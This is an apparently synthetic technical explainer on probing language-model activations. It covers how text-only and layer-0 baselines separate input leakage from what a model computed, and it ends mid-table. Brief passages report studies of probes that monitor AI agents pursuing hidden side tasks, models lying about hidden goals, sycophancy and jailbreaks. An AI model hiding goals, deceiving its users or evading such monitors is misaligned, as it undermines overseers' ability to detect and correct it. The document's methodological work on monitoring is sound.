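# Input-layer baselines in probing studies: telling what a model computed from what its input already showed

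## What a probe's score can mean

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a noun. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may not have computed it. A probe can score perfectly by picking up a word or punctuation mark that was already in the raw text. An input-layer baseline checks for this by measuring how well a comparable classifier does on the input before the network processes it.

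### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a learned table with one row of numbers per vocabulary item. The vectors that come out of this lookup are layer 0, or the embedding layer. At layer 0 the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, because no token has yet affected any other. (Some architectures also add a code for the token's position.)

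Then come the layers proper. Each has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, and that running vector is the residual stream. In their survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out the normalisation steps:

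$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

The plain embedding $h_0(x)$ is a term in this sum at every depth. Unless later layers write something that cancels it, whatever a probe could find at layer 0 is still there at layer 40. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for linear classifiers that had to identify the input token from the hidden state. They did very well in the earliest layers and worse in later ones, though there was no smooth progression from wording to meaning.

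A prompt of fifty tokens gives fifty vectors per layer, so the researcher also has to choose a readout position, usually the last token or the average over all tokens (mean pooling). This choice alone can determine the result. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition in the model Llama-3-8B reached 87% accuracy on the averaged vectors of layer 0, where the model had computed nothing. Layer-0 probes on the final token alone stayed close to 50%, because they received only one word of the text, while the average contains a trace of every word.

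### Training and scoring a linear probe

The researcher runs the model on a set of labelled examples and saves one vector $h$ per example, from the chosen layer and readout position. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid function: $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$. Training is ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

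A probe has to be scored on held-out examples. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labelling of them, even a random one, so a perfect training score means almost nothing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), for example, used vectors of 8,192 entries and about 1,200 statements for most of its types of truth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shared no prompts between its training, validation and test sets, and drew every test set from a different distribution than the training data, which is stricter than the usual random split.

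A probe's score is often its accuracy. In work on monitoring, it is more often AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. A property is decodable from a layer if a specified kind of probe recovers it from that layer on held-out data.

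### Where probes came from and what they do now

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Plots of probe performance against layer, called depth curves, have been common ever since. However, the probe at the input had very little information to use. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, and the input has only three channels, so that probe had to tell a thousand classes apart from three numbers. A baseline can therefore be low because the input lacks a usable signal or because the probe received very little of the input.

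In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The earliest probes were therefore trained on vectors much like those now used as the baseline.

Probes now have practical uses. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini because they add almost no computation to what the model already does. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts with and without knowing falsehoods, then used them to detect AI agents that were pursuing a hidden side task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor given only the text of the agent's actions.

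Scores this high are common but can be fragile. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed, unless the training data had included varied styles. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 within every domain tested, but their probes for ordinary truth dropped to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

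### Three sources of one score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents anger. She collects 500 angry messages and 500 calm ones, and by chance every angry message ends in "!" and every calm one in ".". She trains a probe at the last token. At layer 0 the probe receives only two different vectors, the embeddings of "!" and ".", and it separates them without error. At layer 20 it also scores 100%, since the difference is still in the residual stream. Testing on held-out messages does not reveal the problem, because they have the same punctuation.

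If a chat format puts the same marker after every message and she probes at that marker, layer 0 gives exactly 50%, because the vector is identical for all thousand messages. Within a layer or two, attention can copy information about the punctuation to the marker, and the score jumps to 100%. The jump comes only from this copying, but on a depth curve it looks as if the model has computed whether somebody is angry.

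A score like hers can come from any of three places, usually from a mixture:

- The input. A shallow feature of the text predicts the label, which is called input leakage. A classifier on the raw text, with no access to the model, measures how far such features go, and the same probe on layer 0 measures how much of them is linearly available in the embeddings. Test messages with the punctuation swapped take the shortcut away altogether.
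- The probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected to the thermometer comparison and preferred to think of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is to give every word type a random label and see how well the probe learns that; the gap between its real accuracy and this one is its selectivity.
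- The model's computation. This is what the researcher hoped to find. Even here, some of the gain may owe nothing to training: in Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, probe error went from 8% to 2% through layers with random weights. Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much the architecture does unaided. Causal tests, which change the activations and watch the output, then ask whether the signal does anything.

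### No layer adds information

It is tempting to describe the good case by saying that the deeper layers contain information about anger that the input lacked. They cannot. Write $Y$ for the label, $x$ for the input and $h$ for the activations at some layer. The mutual information $I(Y;x)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the model calculates $h$ from $x$ by a fixed procedure, $x$ and $h$ together reveal no more about $Y$ than $x$ alone, and the chain rule for information gives

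$$I(Y;x) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;x \mid h)$$

The last term is never negative, so $I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x)$, which is the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the two sides are equal for the full sequence of activations, because two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The activations of BERT, the language model they studied, therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence does. On their reading, searching the activations for information about syntax is pointless because the answer is known beforehand.

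Alain and Bengio had seen the same difficulty in 2016 and drew a milder lesson, that a network's contribution is to put information into a convenient form. They compared a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph is useful to a person who needs to escape the lion.

Since "computed" cannot mean "added", the rest of this report says that a model has computed a property if its layers made the property decodable by a stated family of probes that could not already decode it from the input. For example, suppose there are four invented film reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are favourable and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each pair contains "very", "not", "good" and "bad" once, so the averaged layer-0 word vectors of the two favourable reviews have the same sum as those of the two unfavourable ones.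 No weighted sum can then score both favourable reviews above both unfavourable ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. If a linear probe at layer 10 classifies all four correctly, the model has computed favourability with respect to linear probes.

But a probe with one hidden layer can get all four right at layer 0, because it can combine "not" with "bad" itself. For that family of probes, the model had nothing left to compute. Only the probe has changed; the model is the same, and so is the label, which carries one bit throughout. The usual reason for preferring linear probes is that later parts of the model can easily use a property that is represented simply. That is a reasonable assumption about how models work, but the inequality neither supports nor undermines it.

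The choice of baseline matters just as much. For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues started from 3.61 bits of uncertainty per word. A probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits. A probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39, and a probe given only the word's identity, with no pretrained vector, reduced it to 0.64. BERT's contribution is therefore 4.4% of the total when measured against fastText and 11.4% when measured against word identity. For Basque, the estimate against fastText was slightly negative, which the data-processing inequality rules out for true information. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning from finite data. In practice, then, a probe's score measures how easily that probe can extract the label with a given amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues called for a proper definition of that ease but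 did not give one. Voita and Titov (2020) offered one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, which counts the effort a probe needs as well as its final quality.

The argument assumes one fixed model, a condition that recent work has started to test. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one of them lying, and stripped the reasoning so that the transcripts were structurally identical. Their probe distinguished the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. Here the label depends on the model's weights as well as the text, so activations can contain information that the transcript does not. The inequality still applies in full to properties of the text itself, which most probing studies examine.

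### Decodable, computed, used

A high score supports the claim that a label is decodable. Researchers often go on to claim that the model computed the property, and then that the model uses it, but each claim can be true without the others. In the punctuation example, the label is decodable at every layer even though the model computed none of it, and the model may well use the "!" in generating its reply. A model can also compute something and never use it. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

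The label a probe decodes may also stand in for a different property from the one in the paper's title. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for the truth of simple statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same kind of statement, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They may have detected whether the subject and predicate usually go together, which would lead them to score "Paris is not in France" as true. That explanation is a guess, but something other than truth must have produced the scores in those layers, because a probe that detected truth would not reverse its ranking on negated statements. In the middle layers, the same training data yield a probe that handles negation.

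Ying and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that separates true from false in every domain they studied. When they pushed the model's activations along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made it perform slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the most general truth direction to arrive at true answers.

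## Measuring what the text alone predicts

The simplest check for input leakage is to train a classifier on the raw text with the probe's labels and compare its score with the probe's on the same test examples. If a classifier that uses only word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.97, a probe's AUROC of 0.98 is weak evidence about what the model computed.

The practice comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that classifiers given only the second sentence did far better than chance, although that sentence alone should not be enough to decide the answer. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reported biases in the standard datasets for edge probing, which tests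 whether token vectors encode grammatical relations. On those datasets, probes on pretrained encoders had often scored about the same as probes on random encoders. After the biases were removed, probes on the pretrained encoders scored clearly higher, so artifacts can hide a model's contribution as well as create the appearance of one.

### From text length to sentence encoders

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran several text classifiers alongside probes for harmful requests. The main dataset was XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "kill" appears both in a safe question about how to kill a Python process and in an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

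| Text classifier | What it can use | What it misses | AUROC on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of characters | Differences in length | Everything else | 0.508 |
| Single words | Which words occur, and how often | Word order; words absent from the training texts | 0.679 |
| Single words and adjacent pairs | Short phrases such as "not bad" | Links between distant words | 0.680 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | Stems, endings, spelling | Order and meaning | 0.728 |

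The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the same prompts. Word fragments separated the classes well above chance, even in a dataset designed to defeat keyword matching.

The word classifiers turn each text into a list of numbers, one per vocabulary word, and logistic regression learns one weight per word. Most studies first rescale the counts by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. If $n_t$ of the $N$ training texts contain the word $t$, its value in text $d$ is

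$$\mathrm{tfidf}(t,d) = \mathrm{count}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

With 1,000 training texts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of log 1 = 0 and drops out, while a word that occurs in ten gets log 100, or about 4.6. Software packages compute the factor in slightly different ways. The factor adds no information, since it only multiplies each word's count by a constant. But logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, and the rescaling reduces the penalty for relying on rare words.

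Default settings can hide leakage. In scikit-learn, the Python library that Tsatsos used, the standard word splitter converts text to lower case and drops punctuation and one-letter words, so it would miss the exclamation marks that marked every angry message in the earlier example. Character sequences usually include them, which is one reason to run both kinds of baseline.

Some studies add a baseline that trains logistic regression on the frozen output of a sentence encoder, a separate language model that turns a whole text into one vector. The encoder's layers allow this classifier to recognise synonyms and paraphrases, but they may also compute the property being probed, which makes the baseline ambiguous. If the classifier matches the probe, the label may be easy to predict from the text's wording, or both models may have computed the property. If the classifier does worse, the encoder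 may simply be a weaker model.

The choice of text baseline can change the score a probe has to beat by a wide margin. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a classifier on vectors from the encoder BGE sorted texts into tiers with 72.9% accuracy, while TF-IDF reached 47.3%. BGE was the model under study, but if someone had used it as the text baseline for a larger model, the baseline would have been about 26 points higher, and an unknown part of that difference would have come from BGE's own computation. An encoder does not always give a higher baseline. On the main test in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compared probes with both kinds of baseline, the encoder E5 scored 84.1% and word and character sequences scored 86.0%. An encoder's score is worth reporting, but it compares two models rather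 than measuring what the text alone predicts.

### Matching the probe's conditions

The text classifier should use the same training examples, splits and metric as the probe. It should also use the same text, which is easy to get wrong because activations at a late token can depend on everything before it.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to tell whether a model gives in when the user pushes back. The probes used activations from the last token of the whole conversation, but the baseline, a TF-IDF classifier, used only the text of the responses, so useful information in the earlier turns could help the probes but not the baseline.

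The mismatch may be larger in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which probed for factors such as intention and foreknowledge in stories about blame. In three of the five models, the probes beat a TF-IDF classifier at most layers. The classifier used the scenario text, while the probes used the position just before the model's verdict, and the prompts had asked the model to reason step by step first. By then the model may already have written that a character acted on purpose, and a TF-IDF classifier given that reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

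Probes also have an advantage over text classifiers because researchers can choose which layer to probe. Picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the probe's margin over the text classifier, so Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training data, and Choo and colleagues used a separate validation set.

Splitting the data into training and test sets needs the most care. Random splitting assumes that the examples are independent, but researchers often write probing data from templates or in matched pairs. They usually address this by keeping related examples on the same side of the split. Choo and colleagues wrote eight queries for each scenario, one per class, and kept them together. Tsatsos held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. Yu and colleagues held out whole scenario types in their controlled stories and trained separate probes for Chinese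 and English so that no test item had its translation in the training set.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much the train-test split can change a probe's measured accuracy. Yen used NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset in which the correct answer in a passage is replaced with a wrong one of the same type, so that the passage conflicts with what a model learned in training. Yen trained a logistic regression on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell the original version of each example from the altered one. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when the rows were split at random and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split.

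An accuracy of 0.244 on a two-way task is far worse than guessing, and a simple model shows how it can come about. Write the activations for example $i$ as $m_i + \delta$ with the conflict and $m_i - \delta$ without it. Here $m_i$ is whatever the two versions share (the question, the topic, most of the passage), and $\delta$ is the effect of the conflict, which for simplicity is the same in every pair. A linear probe gives them the scores

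$$w^\top m_i + w^\top\delta + b \quad\text{and}\quad w^\top m_i - w^\top\delta + b$$

If only the version with the conflict is in the training set, the probe can fit its label by making $w^\top m_i$ large, in effect memorising the example. It can easily do this because it has 3,584 weights and at most 852 training rows. The other version, in the test set, has the same $m_i$, so it gets the same high score and is misclassified. If both versions are in the training set, memorising $m_i$ doesn't help because it raises both scores equally, and only $\delta$ can separate them.

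A probe that relied on $m_i$ alone would misclassify every test row whose partner was in the training set. In an 80/20 split, that is about four in five test rows. If the probe guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be roughly 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Yen's figure lies between this and chance, as one would expect if the probe also picked up a little of $\delta$.

Scores fall below chance only when the near-copies have opposite labels. When they share a label, as paraphrases do, the same memorising raises the score with no visible sign of a problem. Text classifiers memorise too, so they need the grouped split just as much. Yen adds that accuracy from a leaky split is not a sound basis for choosing a layer. When both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the best layer scored about 0.88.

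### How close word counts come

Text classifiers are often nearly as accurate as probes. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted word counts, reached 54.6% on the same split. Word counts alone are therefore enough to get about 45 of the 54 points by which the probe beats chance.

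Several comparisons for safety-related labels use AUROC. Baez and colleagues studied two kinds of sycophancy: factual, where the model accepts a false claim it had earlier corrected, and opinion, where it adopts a view it had earlier declined to endorse. Each of their datasets had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran TF-IDF on public datasets for sentiment, toxicity, moderation and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Their probe scores below are from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they trained the probes on.

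| Label | Study | Text classifier | Probe | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | Lee and Kondor | 0.981 | 0.974 | −0.007 |
| Factual sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | Baez and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| Moderation | Lee and Kondor | 0.874 | 0.890 | +0.016 |
| Opinion sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | Baez and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
| Factual sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | Baez and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.91 | +0.03 |
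| Toxicity | Lee and Kondor | 0.903 | 0.976 | +0.073 |
| Opinion sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | Baez and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| Sentiment | Lee and Kondor | 0.834 | 0.975 | +0.141 |
| Harmful requests, XSTest | Tsatsos | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 | +0.15 to +0.20 |

(Baez and colleagues give their Gemma margins as 0.01 to 0.03, presumably from unrounded scores.)

The sycophancy scores are unsurprising because a language model had cut each response down to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in. What remains is often a stock phrase, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it had given in or "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it had not. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so the information was in the text. Baez and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the activations, particularly in Llama, must capture at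 least some structure that is "not recoverable from text alone". They showed only that one word-count classifier, given part of the conversation, did not recover it.

The same doubt applies to the main finding of Baez and colleagues, that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. Part of their evidence is that a probe trained on factual sycophancy dropped to 0.61 on opinion sycophancy. A word counter would also lose accuracy if the two kinds come in different stock phrases. They report TF-IDF scores only within each kind, and settling this would require training TF-IDF on one kind and testing it on the other. They also found that the effects of steering with vectors from one kind carried over poorly to the other in Llama, which is separate evidence for their view.

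The probes have a much clearer lead on sentiment, which Lee and Kondor attribute to phenomena such as negation and sarcasm that word counts capture poorly. The lead held when they transferred the probe to Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B with a linear map fitted on unlabelled text, where it scored 0.966 and 0.972. But the jailbreaking probe fell to 0.669 on Mistral, far below the 0.981 that TF-IDF reached without any model.

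Some of these margins also depend on the number of labels. Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF classifier scored 0.668 on toxicity with 25 training labels, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with all of the roughly 5,000 available. A text classifier must learn every word's relevance from the labelled examples, whereas a probe starts from activations that a model learned from enormous amounts of text. If the probing dataset has only a few hundred examples, a low text score may just mean that the classifier had too little to learn from. Retraining it on more labelled text, where that exists, gives a better estimate of what the words predict.

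### Changing the test set

A probe's margin over a text classifier on one test set may not hold on another. Tsatsos applied the classifiers he had trained on XSTest to OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text classifier's score fell from 0.728 to 0.640. The probes' scores fell by more, to between 0.669 and 0.840 depending on the model, and the probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03. He reads this as a partial replication of *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reported that word counts matched probes for malicious requests and that both failed on new distributions.

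Choo and colleagues probed for whether a user's query requires outside information, some processing of that information, or an action that changes something in the world. On their main test, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right for 94.0% of queries, against 83.3% to 86.0% for the text baselines. They then deliberately shifted the test by having a language model write 220 queries with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory lookup, but the query already contains the requested number. On the label that the wording was meant to disguise, the probe was right for 174 of these queries (79.09%) and the baselines for 136 or 137 (61.82% to 62.27%).

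The gain is real, but its meaning differs among the three labels. For processing, predictions from word counts were right on 44.3% of the misleading queries, worse than a coin flip, so the wording was indeed misleading. The probe was right on 67.1%. For actions, word counts still reached 79.5%, and the probe reached 97.3%. Choo and colleagues defined this label by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as looking even if the user probably wants to book. A probe that is better at picking out the main verb would beat word counts here without representing anything as abstract as an effect on the world.

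Text classifiers can also help before any probe is trained. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write training data for probes that detect conversations that might lead to serious harm. The first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers changed the generation procedure and used a word-count classifier to remove samples dominated by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records and red-teaming prompts, where the vocabulary of the synthetic data is less likely to help.

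The probes were compared mainly with language models that classified the text directly. By mean AUROC, the probes on Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than larger prompted models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. This is the right comparison for someone choosing a monitor, particularly as the probes need about a millionth of the compute. It reveals little about what Llama computed, because the competing models can themselves infer the stakes from the text. A sentence encoder is an ambiguous baseline for the same reason.

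### What a margin can support

A high text score shows that the words predict the label, but not that the probe relies on those words, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different features. Lee and Kondor tested this by removing every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. On toxicity, TF-IDF dropped from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe they had transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.951 to 0.969. The removal method partly caused TF-IDF's drop, because TF-IDF's own weights determined which examples to remove. The probe's score is more informative, because it should also have fallen if the probe had depended on the same 50 words.

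In a second test, on toxic and harmless examples with similar vocabulary, the probe's score fell to 0.852 and TF-IDF's to 0.706. Either the probe had relied partly on vocabulary, or the matched examples were harder for other reasons. The keyword test was impossible for jailbreaking because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 keywords. Scores on such data can't show whether a probe detects jailbreaks or their vocabulary.

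A small margin is even weaker evidence when scores are near the maximum. For factual sycophancy in Gemma, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 and the text baseline's was 0.97, so the probe could have beaten the text by at most 0.03. Baez and colleagues tested on a random tenth of 1,000 conversations. With 50 examples per class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.98 is about 0.014. They averaged over five random splits, which shrinks the error somewhat, but a difference of 0.01 could still easily be noise.

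AUROC also compresses differences at the top of its range. Tsatsos uses a standard conversion that assumes the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the two curves, in units of that width, is then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By this formula the Gemma margin of 0.01 is worth 0.24 units, as much as the Llama margin of 0.03 for the same kind of sycophancy. But two-decimal rounding alone leaves the Gemma figure anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The margin therefore cannot show that Gemma computed something beyond the words, and it cannot show the opposite either. It shows that this dataset is too easy to decide the question.

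With such data, a researcher can at least resample the same test examples for both classifiers and compute an interval for the difference in their scores, which is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest. Classifiers with equal scores may still make different errors, so conditional measures are used to estimate what information the activations add beyond the baseline's.

A probe can beat a weak baseline by a large margin even when the model has not computed the property. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier in all eight held-out groups for all four models. But at their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes detected something that word counts missed, but part of it was whether a prompt sounds harmful.

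The extra signal may not depend on context. A word counter that has learned a weight for "furious" has no weight for "livid" if that word never occurred in its training texts. But a pretrained model's embedding matrix typically gives the two words similar vectors, so a probe trained on one can recognise the other at layer 0.

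## Probing the embedding layer

A researcher can find out how much of a probe's score comes from the word vectors alone by training the same probe on layer 0. This embedding baseline takes almost no extra compute, because the model run that produces the deeper activations also produces layer 0. Any improvement from layer 0 to layer 20 may then reflect something the model computed.

### Running the baseline

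Probes of the embedding layer and of later layers should differ only in the layer they read. The researcher uses the same examples, split, readout position and type of probe at every layer, and searches the same range of settings. She then plots the test score for every layer, starting with the embedding layer (layer 0). If she reported only layer 0 and the best layer, readers couldn't tell whether the score rose gradually or all at once, which can mean quite different things.

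Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. A model with 26 layers has 27 places to read the residual stream, because the embeddings come before the first layer. Code that counts layers from zero may call the output of the first layer "layer 0", even though attention has already mixed information between tokens there. This mistake is easy to check for in models such as Llama and Gemma, because a token has exactly the same vector in every sentence at the true layer 0. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position embedding, so their vectors match only when the token is also in the same position.

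Differences in activation scale between layers can also distort the comparison. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of 25 language models, found activations as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Logistic regression usually penalizes the squares of its weights. If the vectors at layer 0 are a hundred times smaller than those at layer 20, the probe needs weights a hundred times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty 10,000 times larger. A penalty tuned at layer 20 would then lower the baseline's accuracy and exaggerate the model's contribution. Standardizing the activations and tuning the penalty separately at each layer corrects this.

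When the label belongs to a single word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, the researcher also has to choose which piece to probe. Li and Subramani used the last piece, while Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, used the first. If a tokenizer splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed", a probe at layer 0 can read the tense from the last piece and the verb from the first. Either choice is defensible, but it affects how high the baseline is.

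### The lexical baseline of 2019

The best precedent for this control is the "lexical baseline" that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) ran for every model and task in *What do you learn from context?* Their probes predicted a grammatical or semantic label from the vectors of one or two marked spans in a sentence. The probes could get information about the rest of the sentence only through those vectors. The baseline was the same probe trained on the model's context-free word vectors.

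The table below gives F1 scores for BERT-large, a 24-layer model. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the gain divided by 100 minus the baseline score.

| Task | Word vectors only | With all layers | Gain | Share of the shortfall removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Type of named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
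| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Who did what to whom | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 | 67% |
| Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |
| Finer properties of participants, such as awareness | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |

Averaged over the tasks, the word vectors reached 75.2 and the full model 87.3. Reporting only the 87.3 would have credited BERT with much that the probe could get from a lookup table. The last column matters because a small gain near the ceiling can remove much of the remaining shortfall. The 8.8-point gain on part of speech removed three quarters of it, while the 2.5-point gain on participants' properties removed very little.

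Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. This is truer of the older models they tested than of BERT, which reduced the shortfall by about the same proportion in deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing as in labelling phrases.

Their results also show why the baseline has to come from the probed model itself, and that a large gain over it can be a sign of poor word vectors. On phrase types, the translation model CoVe rose from a baseline of 56.1 to 81.6, while the language model ELMo rose from 69.1 to 84.6. CoVe gained more but finished lower because its GloVe word vectors gave it a lower baseline. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so they can reflect endings such as "-ing".

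Tenney and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from nearby words. They added a small convolutional layer that let the probe combine each word vector with its immediate neighbours. Averaged over tasks, using one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between ELMo's word vectors and the full model, and using two on each side closed 79%. For phrase types, two on each side were enough to match ELMo. A gain over layer 0 therefore shows that context mattered, but that context may be no more than an adjacent word.

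### What a linear probe can extract at layer 0

Tenney and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer. For a linear probe on averaged vectors, one can work out exactly what the baseline is capable of. Let a text have $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$. With mean pooling, the probe's score before the sigmoid is

$$w^\top\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t)\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v(x_t) + b, \qquad v(x) = w^\top e(x)$$

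The probe is a word-count classifier. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed value, $v(x)$, and the score is the average of the input's token values plus a constant. Word order doesn't affect the score, and "good" has the same value whether or not "not" comes before it.

A probe on the embedding layer is more constrained than a text classifier that learns a separate weight for each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and embeddings have 3,072 entries, so the classifier can learn about 128,000 weights, while the probe learns 3,072 that determine its score for every token. Tokens with similar embeddings must get similar scores unless the probe's weights are very large. This helps with words that never occurred in training, but it can hurt when the label depends on arbitrary differences between similar words. Since either baseline can perform better, it is worth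 running both.

If the probe reads only the last token, the sum reduces to a single term, $v(x_T) + b$. Prompts for chat models normally end with a fixed template, which makes this term the same for every example. The layer-0 probe then scores exactly at chance, as in the anger example, even if every positive example contains the word "bomb" and no negative example does.

The first attention layer is enough to bring that word into view. At the final position, an attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. Suppose for simplicity that there is one head and that distance doesn't affect the weights. The weight on token $x_j$ is then $a(x_j)$ divided by the sum of all the $a$'s, where $a$ depends only on the token, because the final token is always the same. If $g(x_j)$ is the probe's response to what the head copies from $x_j$, and $c$ collects the constants, the probe predicts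 the positive class when

$$\frac{\sum_j a(x_j)\,g(x_j)}{\sum_j a(x_j)} + c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_j a(x_j)\,\bigl[g(x_j) + c\bigr] > 0$$

The right-hand side is again a sum of fixed votes, one per token. Real layers can do more than this because they have many heads and a feed-forward network. But word counting alone can raise a probe's accuracy from 50% to nearly 100% at layer 1.

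| Readout position | What layer 0 provides | What a chance score there means |
| --- | --- | --- |
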